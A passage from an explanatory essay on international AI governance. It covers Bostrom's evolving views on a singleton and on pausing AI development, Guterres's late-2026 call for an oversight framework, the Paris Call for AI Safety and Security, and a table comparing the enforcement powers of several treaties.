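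Bostrom describes a dilemma about enforcement that a singleton once seemed to resolve. A strictly enforced global ban on new AI systems could gradually lead to totalitarianism, or become permanent because no country would be left where development could continue. A loosely enforced ban would leave the work to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. He finds it more attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to work on safety, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, he thinks they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that they had.

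Neither paper recommends a single world authority. The 2025 paper doesn't cite the 2006 note or the 2019 article, and it presents its proposal as an option for the period before full superintelligence. Bostrom has not withdrawn his forecast that a singleton will eventually form. But he now focuses mostly on arrangements that several governments could accept within a few years, and he treats the power to enforce a global rule as a danger as well as a solution.

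### The proposals of late 2026

Governments have also been moving toward modest cooperation, short of a single authority. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common ways to verify risks, and that the companies building AI must be accountable (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

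Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised, among other things, ways to shut systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA called it weak. The signers declare that no state, company or international organization can manage all these risks alone, according to the version reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

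None of the treaties and proposals in the table below comes close to having the two powers that the 2006 definition requires.

| Arrangement | Power over its strongest members | Taxes and territory |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Can restrict their trade in listed substances | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors can report a violation, but five nuclear powers can veto Security Council action | None |
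| Buterin's soft pause | Can stop AI chips that contain the lock | None |
| Bostrom's open global investment | The host can overrule the company; shareholders' keys might restrain the host | Only the host's own |
| Guterres's framework | Testing and oversight, with no means of compulsion proposed so far | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises | None |

Guterres's framework could gain some power over its strongest members if states let its inspectors close a data centre against the host government's wishes. That looks unlikely at present. The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, and in September President Trump had brought together leading executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An AI treaty without those two countries would lack the backing of the states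 strong enough to make others comply, which is what helped non-proliferation most.
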